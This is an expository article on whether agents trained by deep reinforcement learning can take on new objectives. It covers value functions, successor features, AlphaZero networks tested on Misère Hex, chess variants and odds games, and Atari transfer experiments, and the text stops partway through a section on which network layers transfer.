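# Whether agents trained end to end by deep reinforcement learning can be redirected to new objectives

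## What it means to give a trained agent a new objective

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network controls an agent, such as a player in a board game, a character in a video game or a simulated robot, and the only guide to its training is the reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Such agents have mastered chess and Go and have controlled nuclear fusion reactors. Each learned its skill under one objective. In reinforcement learning, an objective is a reward function, and training maximises the total reward over time.

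It is much less clear how useful the skill is once the objective changes. The agent might pursue the new objective at once. It might need more training but learn faster than a fresh network would, or its earlier training might be of little use or even hinder learning. The answer matters in practice because training from scratch on a hard problem typically takes billions of interactions with the environment (Jeen, 2025, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*). It also bears on the orthogonality thesis, the philosophical claim that in principle almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

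### The parts of the problem

Researchers usually describe the agent's environment as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state s, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and the agent takes an action a. The environment's dynamics determine the probability of each possible next state s′, given s and a. The reward function assigns a number r to each step. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. A discount γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its size, and a reward two steps later counts for 0.81.

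A value function estimates the total discounted reward that lies ahead. The most useful version, Q, gives the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of the coming steps, and E is the average over everything that chance may bring. The sum has a convenient property. Everything after its first term is just the value of the next situation, discounted once, so

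Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

where a′ is the action that the policy picks in s′. This is the Bellman equation. For the best possible policy, a′ is whichever action has the highest Q in s′, and an agent that knows these optimal values needs nothing else in order to act well. It simply takes the action with the highest number.

Q is a single number that combines the rewards with the order in which they arrive, and that order depends on the policy and the dynamics (*Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) observe in *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* that even a reward change confined to a few states can alter values everywhere, because the value of every earlier state includes what happens in those few.

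### End-to-end training

In a small problem, a table can hold one value for every state and action. A video game has too many possible screens for that, so a neural network estimates the values instead. The best-known early example is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2013 and which learned to play several Atari games from the screen's pixels and changes in the score. The network takes in the pixels and outputs an estimate of Q for each action. The training algorithm compares the estimate for an action the agent took with a better-informed target, which is the reward that followed plus γ times the highest estimate at the next screen. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference. To make training more stable, the algorithm samples stored past play and computes the target with an older copy of the network.

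Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls methods of this kind value-based and discusses them alongside policy-based methods, which adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable when a high total reward has followed it. Both allow end-to-end training, in which the reward signal alone trains the whole network, from observation to action, with no earlier training on other data. The reward then influences the layers that pick out shapes on the screen as much as the layers that choose the move. If a feature of the screen does not affect the total reward, it does not affect the error either, and nothing in the training favours keeping information about it.

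### Factored and amortised agents

How easily an agent can take on a new objective depends a good deal on how it stores the old one. A factored agent has separate components: a world model that predicts what follows from an action, a reward function that scores the predicted outcomes, and a planner that searches for the actions with the best predicted score. An engineer can change the objective by replacing the reward function and leaving the rest alone. An amortised agent learns what to do during training and stores the result in the weights of a policy or value network. It then acts with one pass through the network and no search, and it has no separate reward function to replace. It is called amortised because the computation done in training is spread over all later decisions, each of which needs little more.

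A corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, is enough to show the difference. The agent can step left or right, an episode ends when it reaches either end, and γ is 0.9. Reward A pays 1 for reaching cell 5 and nothing otherwise. Reward B pays 1 for reaching cell 1. Under A, stepping right from cell 3 is worth 0.9, since the payment comes one step later. Stepping left from cell 3 is worth 0.729, because the agent would have to turn round and come back, and the payment would come three steps later. The optimal values for the three middle cells are these:

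| Cell | Left, under A | Right, under A | Left, under B | Right, under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 |

If B replaces A and the agent starts in cell 3, an amortised agent that learned its values under A compares 0.729 with 0.9, steps right twice and earns 0. It retains what it learned about the corridor only in values that also depend on reward A. An agent with a model of the corridor and a copy of the new reward function recomputes the values, steps left twice and earns 0.9 without practice.

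A design between these two stores predictions of where the agent will go instead of the reward it will receive. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) developed it in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* for the case where the reward changes and the dynamics stay the same. In its simplest form, the agent keeps a discounted count of its future visits to each cell, and the value of an action is the sum of each count times that cell's reward. An agent that always moves right and starts by stepping right from cell 3 has a count of 1 for cell 4 and 0.9 for cell 5. These counts give a value of 0.9 under reward A and 0 under reward B. The 0 is the correct value of the old behaviour under the new reward. Stepping left from cell 3 also gets 0, because its counts are for an agent that turns round in cell 2. Separating the reward from the dynamics is therefore not enough if every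 stored prediction is based on the old policy. Barreto and colleagues address this by using a set of policies rather than a single one.

Many practical agents combine a model with a trained policy. Murphy distinguishes planning at decision time from planning in the background. Dyna, an algorithm from 1991, plans in the background. Its world model generates imaginary experience, and the agent trains its policy on it. Jeen credits Dyna with the framework for most later work of this kind. Because the agent acts from this amortised policy, it would have to retrain the policy after a change of reward, though it could do so without further contact with the real environment. The game-playing systems AlphaZero and MuZero search before each move, but networks trained under the old reward guide the search. A world model learned under one reward can also lack information that another reward depends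 on.

Designers accept these compromises because pure planning takes a lot of computation and is sometimes impractical. For example, the tree search in AlphaZero and MuZero suits games with a limited list of moves, but Jeen considers it infeasible for the continuous actions that most real-world control problems involve.

### What exactly has changed

A "new task" can change an agent's reward, the dynamics of its environment, or what it observes, but only a change in reward gives it a new objective. Jeen's example is a smart thermostat that has learned to keep a home at 22°C. If it now has to keep the home at 18°C, only the reward changes. If it moves to an office block and still has to maintain 22°C, the reward stays the same but the dynamics change, because the new building warms and cools differently. If a new sensor reports in Fahrenheit, only the agent's observations change.

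The only clean test of whether an agent's competence is separable from its objective is to change the reward and hold everything else fixed. If an agent fails because it cannot read a new sensor, the failure is not evidence about whether its skill depends on its old objective. Even an agent with a factored design can fail when something other than the reward changes. If the left and right buttons in the corridor swapped places, the planning agent would keep pressing left to reach cell 1, but it would move right each time and finish in cell 5.

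That test is uncommon. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) catalogues 55 environments for testing agents in unfamiliar conditions. The reward varies in 20 of them, but never on its own. Ten vary only in appearance and nine only in the starting state, while 34 combine several kinds of variation. This is partly because it is fairly easy to redraw a scene or rearrange its objects, whereas a designer who varies the reward must also decide how the agent will find out about it. The wider literature also mixes different kinds of change. Robotics researchers speak of transfer when they move a controller from a simulator to a real machine, but this changes the dynamics, the appearance or both, as *Explore-Go* (2024) notes, and usually leaves the reward the same.

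Variants of a commercial game are especially hard to classify. In the Atari game Space Invaders, a difficulty switch widens the player's cannon. This changes both the picture and the game itself, because a wider cannon is easier to hit. Rusu and colleagues, who used such variants to study transfer, acknowledge that the variants do not fit neatly into the usual categories. A poor result on a variant could come from any of the changes, so it is weak evidence about how an agent handles a new objective.

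### Three tests and their baselines

Zero-shot transfer is the agent's performance on the new objective with its weights frozen and no prior training on that objective. Kirk and colleagues still allow an agent with a memory to adjust its behaviour within a single episode, as long as it has had no earlier practice in the test conditions.

When only the reward changes, however, we can sometimes learn very little from this test. If the policy's only input is the state of the environment, a new reward function does not change that input, so a frozen network without memory behaves exactly as it did before. The corridor agent could not turn left for reward B even if its weights encoded how to do so, and its score measures only how well the old behaviour suits the new reward.

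One remedy is to supply the goal as an input. A goal-conditioned agent has a policy that takes a state and a goal, and it trains on many goals, typically with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. It can then be given a new goal without changing its weights. According to Jeen, this works because the agent trains on so many goals that the new one may resemble one of them, so a good score is stronger evidence that the agent can be redirected when the new goal is far from the training goals. Jeen also finds that the method is limited to objectives that consist of reaching some state, and that it has no principled way to improve on objectives that reward the agent for how it behaves throughout.

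The remaining test is fine-tuning, which means training the same network further on the new objective. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists several measures of the result, including the agent's initial performance, its final performance and the time it needs to reach a chosen threshold.

Fine-tuning can go wrong when earlier training leaves an agent worse off than a fresh one, which researchers call negative transfer. Suppose the agent in the corridor keeps its table of values from reward A, always takes the action with the higher value, and after each step replaces that action's value with the one that the Bellman equation gives under B. Its first trip to cell 5 brings no reward, so the value of stepping right from cell 4 drops to 0. The values of steps between the middle cells shrink but never reach 0, because each update sets a value to nine tenths of the best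 value in the cell the agent enters. Stepping left from cell 2 still has the value 0 that it had under A, so the agent wanders among the middle cells for ever and never takes the one step that earns a reward. A fresh agent that starts with every value at 0 and breaks ties at random has an even chance of finding cell 1 in each episode. Practical algorithms add some random exploration, which would eventually lead the old agent to cell 1, but it would still have started at a disadvantage.

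Only a comparison with a fresh network could reveal this, so all three tests need a from-scratch baseline, a new network trained only on the new objective. For a zero-shot score, the baseline indicates what is achievable. The agent's own score on the old objective is a poor substitute. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random is likely to show no gap between training and test performance, and that the size of the gap may mean little when the two reward functions are not comparable. For a goal-conditioned agent, a specialist trained on the one goal shows how much performance the agent loses by covering many goals.

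Researchers who fine-tune an agent risk crediting its earlier training with progress that any network would have made. Jeen encountered such a case when changing the data rather than the objective. After 250,000 steps on a larger, better dataset, networks that had first trained on a small, poor one performed no better than networks that had started from scratch.

The baseline also needs a suitable training budget. Rusu and colleagues trained agents on the basic version of an Atari game for 200 million steps, then fine-tuned them on a variant for 10 million. They reported the results as a percentage of the score of an expert trained from scratch on the variant for 200 million steps. A fine-tuned agent can look weak by this measure because it has had a twentieth of the expert's practice on the variant. To isolate the effect of the earlier training, they also trained a new network from scratch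 on the variant for 10 million steps. In Freeway, these new networks reached a significant level within that budget, so transfer explains less of a good fine-tuned score there than it might seem to. Rusu and colleagues also stress that the experts were generally not near-optimal, so a transferred agent that beats one may still play badly.

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) calls transfer weak when a comparison leaves out the agent's earlier training, and strong when it counts that training in full. If the earlier training counts, fine-tuning for a single Atari variant takes 210 million steps, more than the 200 million that the expert used. Fine-tuning takes fewer steps overall when one trained agent serves many objectives. Space Invaders has 32 versions, and one basic agent plus 31 rounds of fine-tuning would take 510 million steps,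 against 6.4 billion for 32 separate experts. Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on how well the fine-tuned agents play.

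## AlphaZero-style networks and the reversed win condition of Hex

Board games let a designer change an agent's objective and almost nothing else, by reversing the winning condition while keeping the same board, pieces and legal moves. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a good agent to test this way because it learned chess, shogi and Go to a superhuman level purely through self-play. It is also partly factored, because before each move it searches ahead using the exact rules of the game, including the winning condition. Its programmers supply these rules, whereas its successor MuZero has to learn them. AlphaZero's search can therefore use a new objective immediately, but the network that guides the search cannot.

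### How AlphaZero chooses a move and learns

Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces the basic design of chess programs to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Such a program has a search function, which looks ahead, and an evaluation function, which scores the positions the search reaches. In AlphaZero, a neural network provides the evaluation. It produces two outputs, called heads, for a position s. The policy head gives a probability P(a) for each move a, as a first guess at which moves are worth searching. The value head gives a single number v that predicts the result for the player to move, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

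The search, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each iteration starts at the current position and works down the tree. At every position on the way it follows the move with the highest score:

Q(a) + C · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value the search has found so far below move a, from the point of view of the player making the move. N is the number of visits to the position, N(a) is the number of those visits that continued with a, and C is a constant. The second term is large for a move that the policy head favours and the search has rarely tried. When the iteration reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and takes its value v from the network, or uses the true result if the game is over. It then updates the average of every move on the path with this value. After a fixed number of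 iterations, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

Training begins with random weights. AlphaZero plays games against itself and stores each position together with π, the share of visits that each move received in the search, and z, the final result of the game. It then adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which in its basic form is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(a)

The first term trains the value head to predict the actual results. The second is smallest when the policy head's probabilities, P, match the shares of visits, π. The search usually finds better moves than the policy head alone, so training P towards π means the next round of games starts from a stronger network.

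The winning condition determines z directly and influences π through the finished games and the values that the search encounters. After training, both heads are therefore specific to one objective, and neither takes the objective as an input.

### Hex with the winner and loser exchanged

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, tested how networks of this type perform under new rules. One of their games was Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. One player tries to connect the top edge to the bottom with an unbroken chain of stones, and the other tries to connect left to right. Misère Hex has the same rules, except that the player who completes a connection loses.

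Soemers and colleagues used nine games, each with two to six variants, and trained a separate network for every variant. Most variants differed only in board size. The networks were fully convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole board, so the same weights work on a board of any size. Every Hex network had 222,464 parameters. Each training run lasted 20 hours on 8 GPUs and 80 CPU cores, with 400 search iterations per move. For each pair of source and target variants, the transferred network then played 300 games of the target variant against the network trained from scratch on it. Both sides had 800 search iterations per move and searched with the target variant's rules.

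The network trained on 11×11 Hex won 0.00% of its games of 11×11 Misère Hex, and the network trained on Misère Hex won 0.00% of its games of ordinary Hex. Hex networks from four other board sizes also won no games of Misère Hex.

The 11×11 Hex network played well on board sizes it had never encountered, although it lost every game on its own board once the winning condition was reversed. It won all its games on the 13×13 and 19×19 boards against networks trained there. On smaller boards it won 30.33% of its games at 9×9 and 20.33% at 7×7. The perfect scores on the larger boards reflect the weakness of the opponents as much as transfer, because games on large boards are longer and slower to compute, so a network gets through less training in 20 hours. The 19×19 network was so weak that the 7×7 network beat it in 91.67% of games on the 19×19 board.

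The similarity of the objectives also matters. Soemers and colleagues designed a game called Broken Line, in which players try to form a diagonal line of stones. On a 9×9 board, a network trained to make lines of five scored 49.67% when the target was six, and a network trained for six scored 47.17% when the target was five. Draws may partly explain why both scores are near 50%, but the two objectives also overlap a great deal, since any line of six contains a line of five. In contrast, good play in Hex is close to the worst possible play in Misère Hex.

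Without search, the frozen network could only have kept playing regular Hex. These agents did search, using the correct rules, so the score of 0.00% mainly reflects the search.

### Why the correct rules do not repair wrong values

A small example shows how the search can fail. Suppose a player in Misère Hex must choose between move A, which strengthens the player's own chain and eventually loses, and move B, which avoids a connection and eventually wins. A network trained on ordinary Hex gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. From this player's point of view, it values every position below A at 0.8 and every position below B at −0.8. Let C be 1, and let the search try each move once before it applies the formula.

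After those two iterations, the scores are

A: 0.8 + 0.8 × √2 / 2 = 1.37

B: −0.8 + 0.2 × √2 / 2 = −0.66

The search keeps returning to A. As the total number of visits grows, the second term for B slowly rises, but B gets its second visit only at iteration 273 and its third at iteration 601. After 800 iterations, A has 797 visits and B has 3, so the program plays A and loses. Every move in the tree is legal under the rules of Misère Hex, but the new winning condition makes no difference because it applies only to finished games, and the search never reaches one.

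Finished games do correct the average, but it takes many of them. Let f be the share of the visits to A that end in a finished game and return the true result of −1, while the rest return the network's 0.8. The average is then

Q(A) = 0.8 (1 − f) − f = 0.8 − 1.8 f

If nothing corrects the values below B, Q(A) falls to B's −0.8 only when f reaches 8/9, which would require the search to play nearly every line below A to the end.

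On an 11×11 board, which has 121 cells, that is impossible for most of the game. Lagarias and Sleator prove in *Who Wins Misère Hex?* that the losing player can always prolong the game until every cell is full. From an early position, the end may be more than a hundred moves away, and 800 iterations add at most 800 positions to the tree. Near the end of a game, the search reaches actual wins and losses, but earlier moves may already have lost the game.

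Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) point out in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* that, with unlimited iterations, the search would eventually overcome the network's errors. They studied how quickly this happens when a maze's layout changes but the goal stays in place, which tests a change in the dynamics rather than the reward. An agent had to cross an 8×8 grid from one corner to the opposite one, through a gap in each of two walls. After training, they moved the gap in each wall to the opposite side. The standard AlphaZero search had the correct map of the new maze but still did badly, and larger search budgets barely helped. Much of the search followed paths in which the agent repeatedly bumped into a wall where a gap had been. The high value of that spot fell only gradually, through discounting.

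Tamassia and Böhmer then changed the search but not the network. They set C to 0 so that the search would go deep, kept the tree from one move to the next, and cut off any line that returned to a position it had already passed through. With these changes the agent was nearly optimal in every maze, even on a small search budget, so a better search can compensate for wrong values when the real goal is within reach. It is doubtful that the same changes would compensate for wrong values in a Hex network. Cutting off loops mattered most in the mazes, where the agent's return fell to about zero without it, but a game of Hex contains no loops because the stones never leave the board.

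### Why changing the sign of the values does not work either

Misère Hex reverses the result of every finished game. Converting a Hex network to misère Hex by negating the output of its value head gives the right answer for finished boards but the wrong one for many earlier positions, including the empty board on half of all board sizes.

Neither game can end in a draw, because a full board always contains exactly one player's connection. One player must therefore have a winning strategy from the empty board. In ordinary Hex it is the first player, by an argument that Lagarias and Sleator credit to John Nash. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if the stone were not there. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win too, which is a contradiction.

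In Misère Hex, an extra stone can be harmful. Lagarias and Sleator prove that the first player can win on an N×N board when N is even, and the second player can win when N is odd. They prove this by showing that the losing player can force the game to continue until the board is full. The player who fills the last cell then completes a connection and loses. When N is odd, the number of cells is also odd, so the first player fills the last one.

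The value of the empty board for the first player, assuming perfect play, is therefore as follows:

| Board | Hex | Hex value with its sign changed | Misère Hex |
|---|---|---|---|
| N even, such as 10×10 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| N odd, such as 11×11 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

On an even-sized board, the first player can win both Hex and Misère Hex, so changing the sign of the Hex value gives the wrong value for Misère Hex from the start. On the 11×11 board size that Soemers and colleagues used, the changed sign is right for the empty board but wrong for some later positions. Suppose that two empty cells remain and it is White's turn. White's stones fill a whole column except for one cell, and Black's stones fill the rest of the row that crosses the column there, so whoever takes that cell completes a connection. The other empty cell is elsewhere and doesn't affect either connection. White wins at Hex by taking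 the crossing cell. At Misère Hex, White wins by taking the other cell, which forces Black to take the crossing cell and connect. The position is worth 1 to White in both games, but changing the sign would make it −1.

The failure has a general cause. If V is the value of a position for the player to move, perfect play in Hex means that

V(s) = max [ −V(s′) ]

where the maximum is over the positions s′ that one move can reach, and the minus sign is there because it is then the opponent's turn. For the reversed value W = −V, the same equation becomes

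W(s) = min [ −W(s′) ]

So W is the correct Misère Hex value when both players continue to play Hex as well as they can, which means always choosing the worst move for themselves under the new rules. The visit counts in the corridor example had the same limitation.

### What more training recovered

Soemers and colleagues also trained each transferred network for another 20 hours on the target variant. The 11×11 Hex network, which had won no games of Misère Hex against the baseline before this extra training, then won 98.33% of them. Its first 20 hours of training were clearly useful, perhaps because players of both games need to recognise which stones connect or could soon connect, even though completing a connection wins Hex and loses Misère Hex.

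A follow-up experiment gives some support to this explanation. Before the additional training, Soemers and colleagues reset the final convolutional layers, just before the policy and value heads, to random weights. They reasoned that a network with a bad initial policy would generate bad games to learn from, and that a more random start might be better. The results for Misère Hex, as percentages of games won against the baseline, were these:

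| First trained on | No further training | 20 more hours | 20 more hours, final layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 Hex | 0.00 | 56.67 | 87.33 |
| 9×9 Hex | 0.00 | 93.67 | 96.33 |
| 11×11 Hex | 0.00 | 98.33 | 93.00 |
| 13×13 Hex | 0.00 | 57.33 | 73.33 |
| 19×19 Hex | 0.00 | 3.33 | 0.67 |

The 11×11 network kept nearly all of its advantage without its old final layers, so most of what it reused must have been in the earlier layers. Resetting the final layers made little difference overall across the games.

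The 19×19 network is a clear case of negative transfer. After 40 hours of total training, it lost almost every game to a network that had trained for 20 hours. It was initially a weak Hex player, but the same network won 82.33% of its games after fine-tuning on 13×13 Hex with the usual win condition. Loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new, is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Resetting the final layers did not help, which suggests that the obstacle was deeper in the network.

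In the opposite direction, the Misère Hex network won 45.33% of its games of 11×11 Hex after fine-tuning. Over 300 games, that is not clearly different from an even score, so training on Misère Hex seems to have helped very little. Against the same baseline, networks first trained on 7×7 and 9×9 Hex won 81.33% and 73.00%. Training with the same objective on a smaller board was therefore more useful than training with the reversed objective on the 11×11 board.

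Networks transferred less well from Diagonal Hex, another variant with a changed winning condition, in which only diagonal links between cells count towards a connection. Before fine-tuning, networks trained on this game won no games of ordinary Hex except on the 19×19 board, where the baseline was weak. After fine-tuning, the 11×11 network won only 6.33% of its games on the 11×11 Hex board, and the 13×13 network won none on the 13×13 board. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the two rules for connecting may be too different. They also note that ties are common in some variants of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex, so the value head may start with badly mistaken predictions.

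Any single one of these fine-tuned scores may be unreliable, because repeating the training can change it substantially. Soemers and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning between distinct games after adjusting the transferred networks to the width of the baseline. Diagonal Hex and Hex networks already had the same number of parameters, so for these two games the repeat was in effect a second run of the same experiment. The 13×13 score was again 0.00%, but the 11×11 score rose from 6.33% to 42.33%. The score for a 7×7 Diagonal Hex network transferred to Misère Hex fell from 48.67% to 8.67%. Playing 300 games measures the difference between two particular networks well, but not how much results vary between training runs. The best and worst results for Misère Hex seem more reliable, because both changed little when the final layers were reset.

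These results also call for caution because the networks were very small, and larger ones might learn features of the board that are less tied to one objective. In addition, the fine-tuned networks had twice as much training as the baseline. In Narvekar and colleagues' terms, this is evidence of weak transfer, because the comparison doesn't count the first 20 hours of training. The results don't show whether 40 hours of training on Misère Hex alone would have produced a better player than 20 hours on each game. The failures are more striking, however, because those networks lost despite the extra training.

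### Chess under other rules and with missing pieces

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) wanted strong players for nine variants of chess, and they trained AlphaZero from scratch on each one instead of adapting an existing network. Every run used the same settings and lasted a million training steps. Some variants restrict moves, by banning castling for the whole game, banning it for the first ten moves, or limiting pawns to one square at a time. Others add moves, by letting pawns advance two squares from more places on the board, letting them step backwards or sideways, or letting pieces capture others of their own colour. Only one variant changes the objective, by counting stalemate as a win for the player who forces it.

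Tomašev and colleagues studied how well balanced the variants were, so they did not test whether a network trained on classical chess could adapt. Their work shows that one learning algorithm can handle many sets of rules, but not that one trained network can. It also gives a reason to expect trouble with transfer, because they found that the relative values of the pieces differ between variants, and the value head of a classical network would contain the classical values.

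Two more recent studies tested chess networks that choose moves without search. Both networks learned by imitating a conventional chess engine rather than by reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about AlphaZero. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter network on positions labelled with the move chosen by the engine Stockfish, then had it play Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing every white piece.

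The network had never trained on Horde, yet 95.96% of its moves were legal. It played Horde much less well than standard chess, with Lichess ratings of 1178 and 1550 respectively, and came last in a tournament against five weak settings of an engine built for chess variants. It won more games as Black, whose objective had changed, than as White, which had the usual objective but an unfamiliar army. Mészáros and colleagues take this as a sign of some adaptation. But captures are usually good in ordinary chess too, so what the network had already learned suited Black's new objective quite closely, much as making lines of five suits the objective of making six. A network that had learned to avoid captures would have been a harder test of adaptation.

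They also tried Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start but keeps the objective. The network's Lichess rating hardly changed, at 1571, but in matches against weakened versions of Stockfish it dropped from third place to fifth out of six. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a larger fall for an earlier network of the same size, rated 2750 at standard chess, which played closer to amateur level at Chess960. A network's skill can therefore depend partly on familiar positions. A poor result at Horde could come from the unfamiliar board as well as from the new objective, so reversing the win condition of Hex, which leaves the board unchanged, is a cleaner test.

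The most practical attempt to redirect AlphaZero-style chess networks comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's methods. Its developers wanted it to give odds, which means starting without one or more of its pieces to make a game against a human more even. The aim is still to win, so the reward is unchanged, but the starting position is different and so is the opponent, who is part of the agent's environment. Through self-play, a network learns the value of a position against an equally strong player, against whom a missing queen means near-certain defeat.

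According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the ordinary networks' play got rapidly worse as more pieces were missing, despite a search setting meant for games against weaker opponents. The problem was worst without the bishops. The networks seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still there, and they did not account for the weaknesses in the pawn structure that the missing bishops caused.

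The developers solved much of the problem by fine-tuning existing networks on knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). One of the resulting networks played 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman without one of its knights, winning 14, drawing 2 and losing 2. In 2025 a version of Lc0 beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 in blitz games at the same odds (The Spectator, 2025, *Man and machine*).

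The new skill extended to some related handicaps. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games at rook odds against club players and masters. The engine won 18 and lost 5, using a single network for knight, bishop and rook odds. In a later challenge, the engine gave up its queen in return for a knight. The developers had no network for this handicap, so they used one made for rook odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that it scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong titled players. The engine has had more difficulty playing without two rooks than without a queen, but the developers think this may change once they have a network trained for two-rook odds.

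Since the opponents were people and the developers also improved the search, these results do not show how much a fresh network would have gained from the same odds games. Specialising in odds games can also make a network less suited to normal chess. According to its project page, *LeelaQueenOdds*, a network for games it starts without its queen, is unlikely to work properly for normal chess because it rates the queenless starting position as completely equal. That rating is sensible against the opponents it trained for but badly wrong against an equally strong player. The reward was the same in both cases, so a value function can depend on the opponents faced in training even when the objective stays the same.

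## Atari agents when the game changes

AlphaZero's search could use the new rules of Hex, but most agents that play Atari games have neither a search nor a copy of the rules. Each is a single network that turns the screen image into a joystick action, so any flexibility must be in its weights. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly trained such agents on one game and tested them on an altered version or a different game.

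Most of the altered versions change how the game looks or moves but keep the objective, so they cannot directly show whether an agent could pursue a new one. They do show how much an agent has learned about its game beyond what it needs to score well under its exact training conditions, and the agent would have to use that knowledge to pursue a new objective.

### From pixels and score to a policy

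The standard deep Q-network takes in the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Three convolutional layers pass small filters over the frames, a fully connected layer combines the results, and an output layer gives one value for each of up to 18 joystick actions. Early in training the agent mostly acts at random, which is how it comes across rewards in the first place. For each stored step of play, training reduces the loss

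( r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )²

where θ stands for the weights in training, θ⁻ for the older copy that supplies the target, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available at the next screen.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Suppose the ball removes a brick, so that r = 1, the highest value at the next screen is 4, and γ is 0.99. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96. If the network's estimate was 4.5, training raises it slightly. If a designer then changes the reward so that removing a brick subtracts a point, the target becomes −1 + 3.96 = 2.96. Removing the brick still looks worthwhile because the 4 was learned under the old objective. That value will be correct only after the network has relearned the values of later screens, whose targets depend on screens later still. A new reward first corrects the values close to where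 the agent receives it, and the correction then spreads backwards over many updates.

Rusu and colleagues, like many others, clip the reward so that every gain in score counts as 1, whatever its size. A variant that changed only the number of points per alien would therefore leave the network's training objective unchanged.

### The first tests, on other modes of the same game

Many Atari cartridges came with switches that select alternative versions of the game. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained deep Q-networks on the basic versions of four games for 50 million frames, then froze the weights and tested the networks on nine other versions. In eight of the nine, the frozen network scored lower than a network trained from scratch on that version.

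In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic as often as possible. One version changes the basic game only by making some cars speed up and slow down. The transferred agent scored 15.8 on it, while the network trained from scratch scored 29.9. In a version with more and faster traffic, including buses, the transferred agent scored 0.2. Repeating the best single action scores 5.0, so the agent's training left it worse off than ignoring the screen would have. In Space Invaders, the transferred agents scored between 140 and 259, not much better than repeating the best single action, which scored between 175 and 193.

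Farebrother and colleagues suspected overfitting, in which a network adapts to the details of its training conditions instead of learning something more general. They tested the Freeway agent every 500,000 frames as it trained on the basic game. Its scores on the two busiest versions rose at first, then declined while it was still learning. They then tried two standard remedies together: dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, and a penalty on large weights. These raised the score of 0.2 to 5.8, still only about what the single action achieves. The remedies also slowed learning on the basic games. After 50 million frames, the Breakout score was 34.1 instead of 72.5.

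The remedies helped more when fine-tuning followed. A network first trained with them scored 25.4 on the busy version of Freeway after another 50 million frames on that version, while a fresh network scored 4.8 after 50 million frames. Across the nine versions, fine-tuned networks that had first trained with the remedies beat fresh networks trained for 50 million frames in eight. In six, they also beat fresh networks trained for 100 million frames, which equals the fine-tuned networks' total training.

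Farebrother and colleagues suggest that the old weights help in Freeway because a fresh network seldom gets the chicken across a busy road, so it has almost no rewards to learn from. A network with the old weights already moves the chicken up and sometimes gets it across. In the corridor example, by contrast, the old habit led away from the only reward. Old habits can also be unhelpful in Atari games. In HERO, where the player moves through mines to rescue trapped miners, a network trained without dropout or the weight penalty scored 497 after fine-tuning on a version that starts at a later level. Fresh networks averaged 1,425, although their scores varied enormously between runs.

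An even smaller change can break a policy. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt Amidar, in which the player earns points by travelling along the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. They started a trained agent from its usual position with one line segment already filled in. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, but it earned only about a tenth of its usual reward.

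### Which layers transfer

A network might have learned to read the screen in a way that is useful for other tasks, even if its choice of moves is too specialised to transfer. In *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?* (2020), Tyo and Lipton tried to separate the two. They trained a five-layer version of Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, on Berzerk, Krull or River Raid. They then copied its first two or four layers into a new network, gave the other layers random weights, and trained the new network on the same game or one of the other two. They froze the copied layers in half of these runs and let training change them in the other half. The experiment took 111 training runs and more than 35 days.

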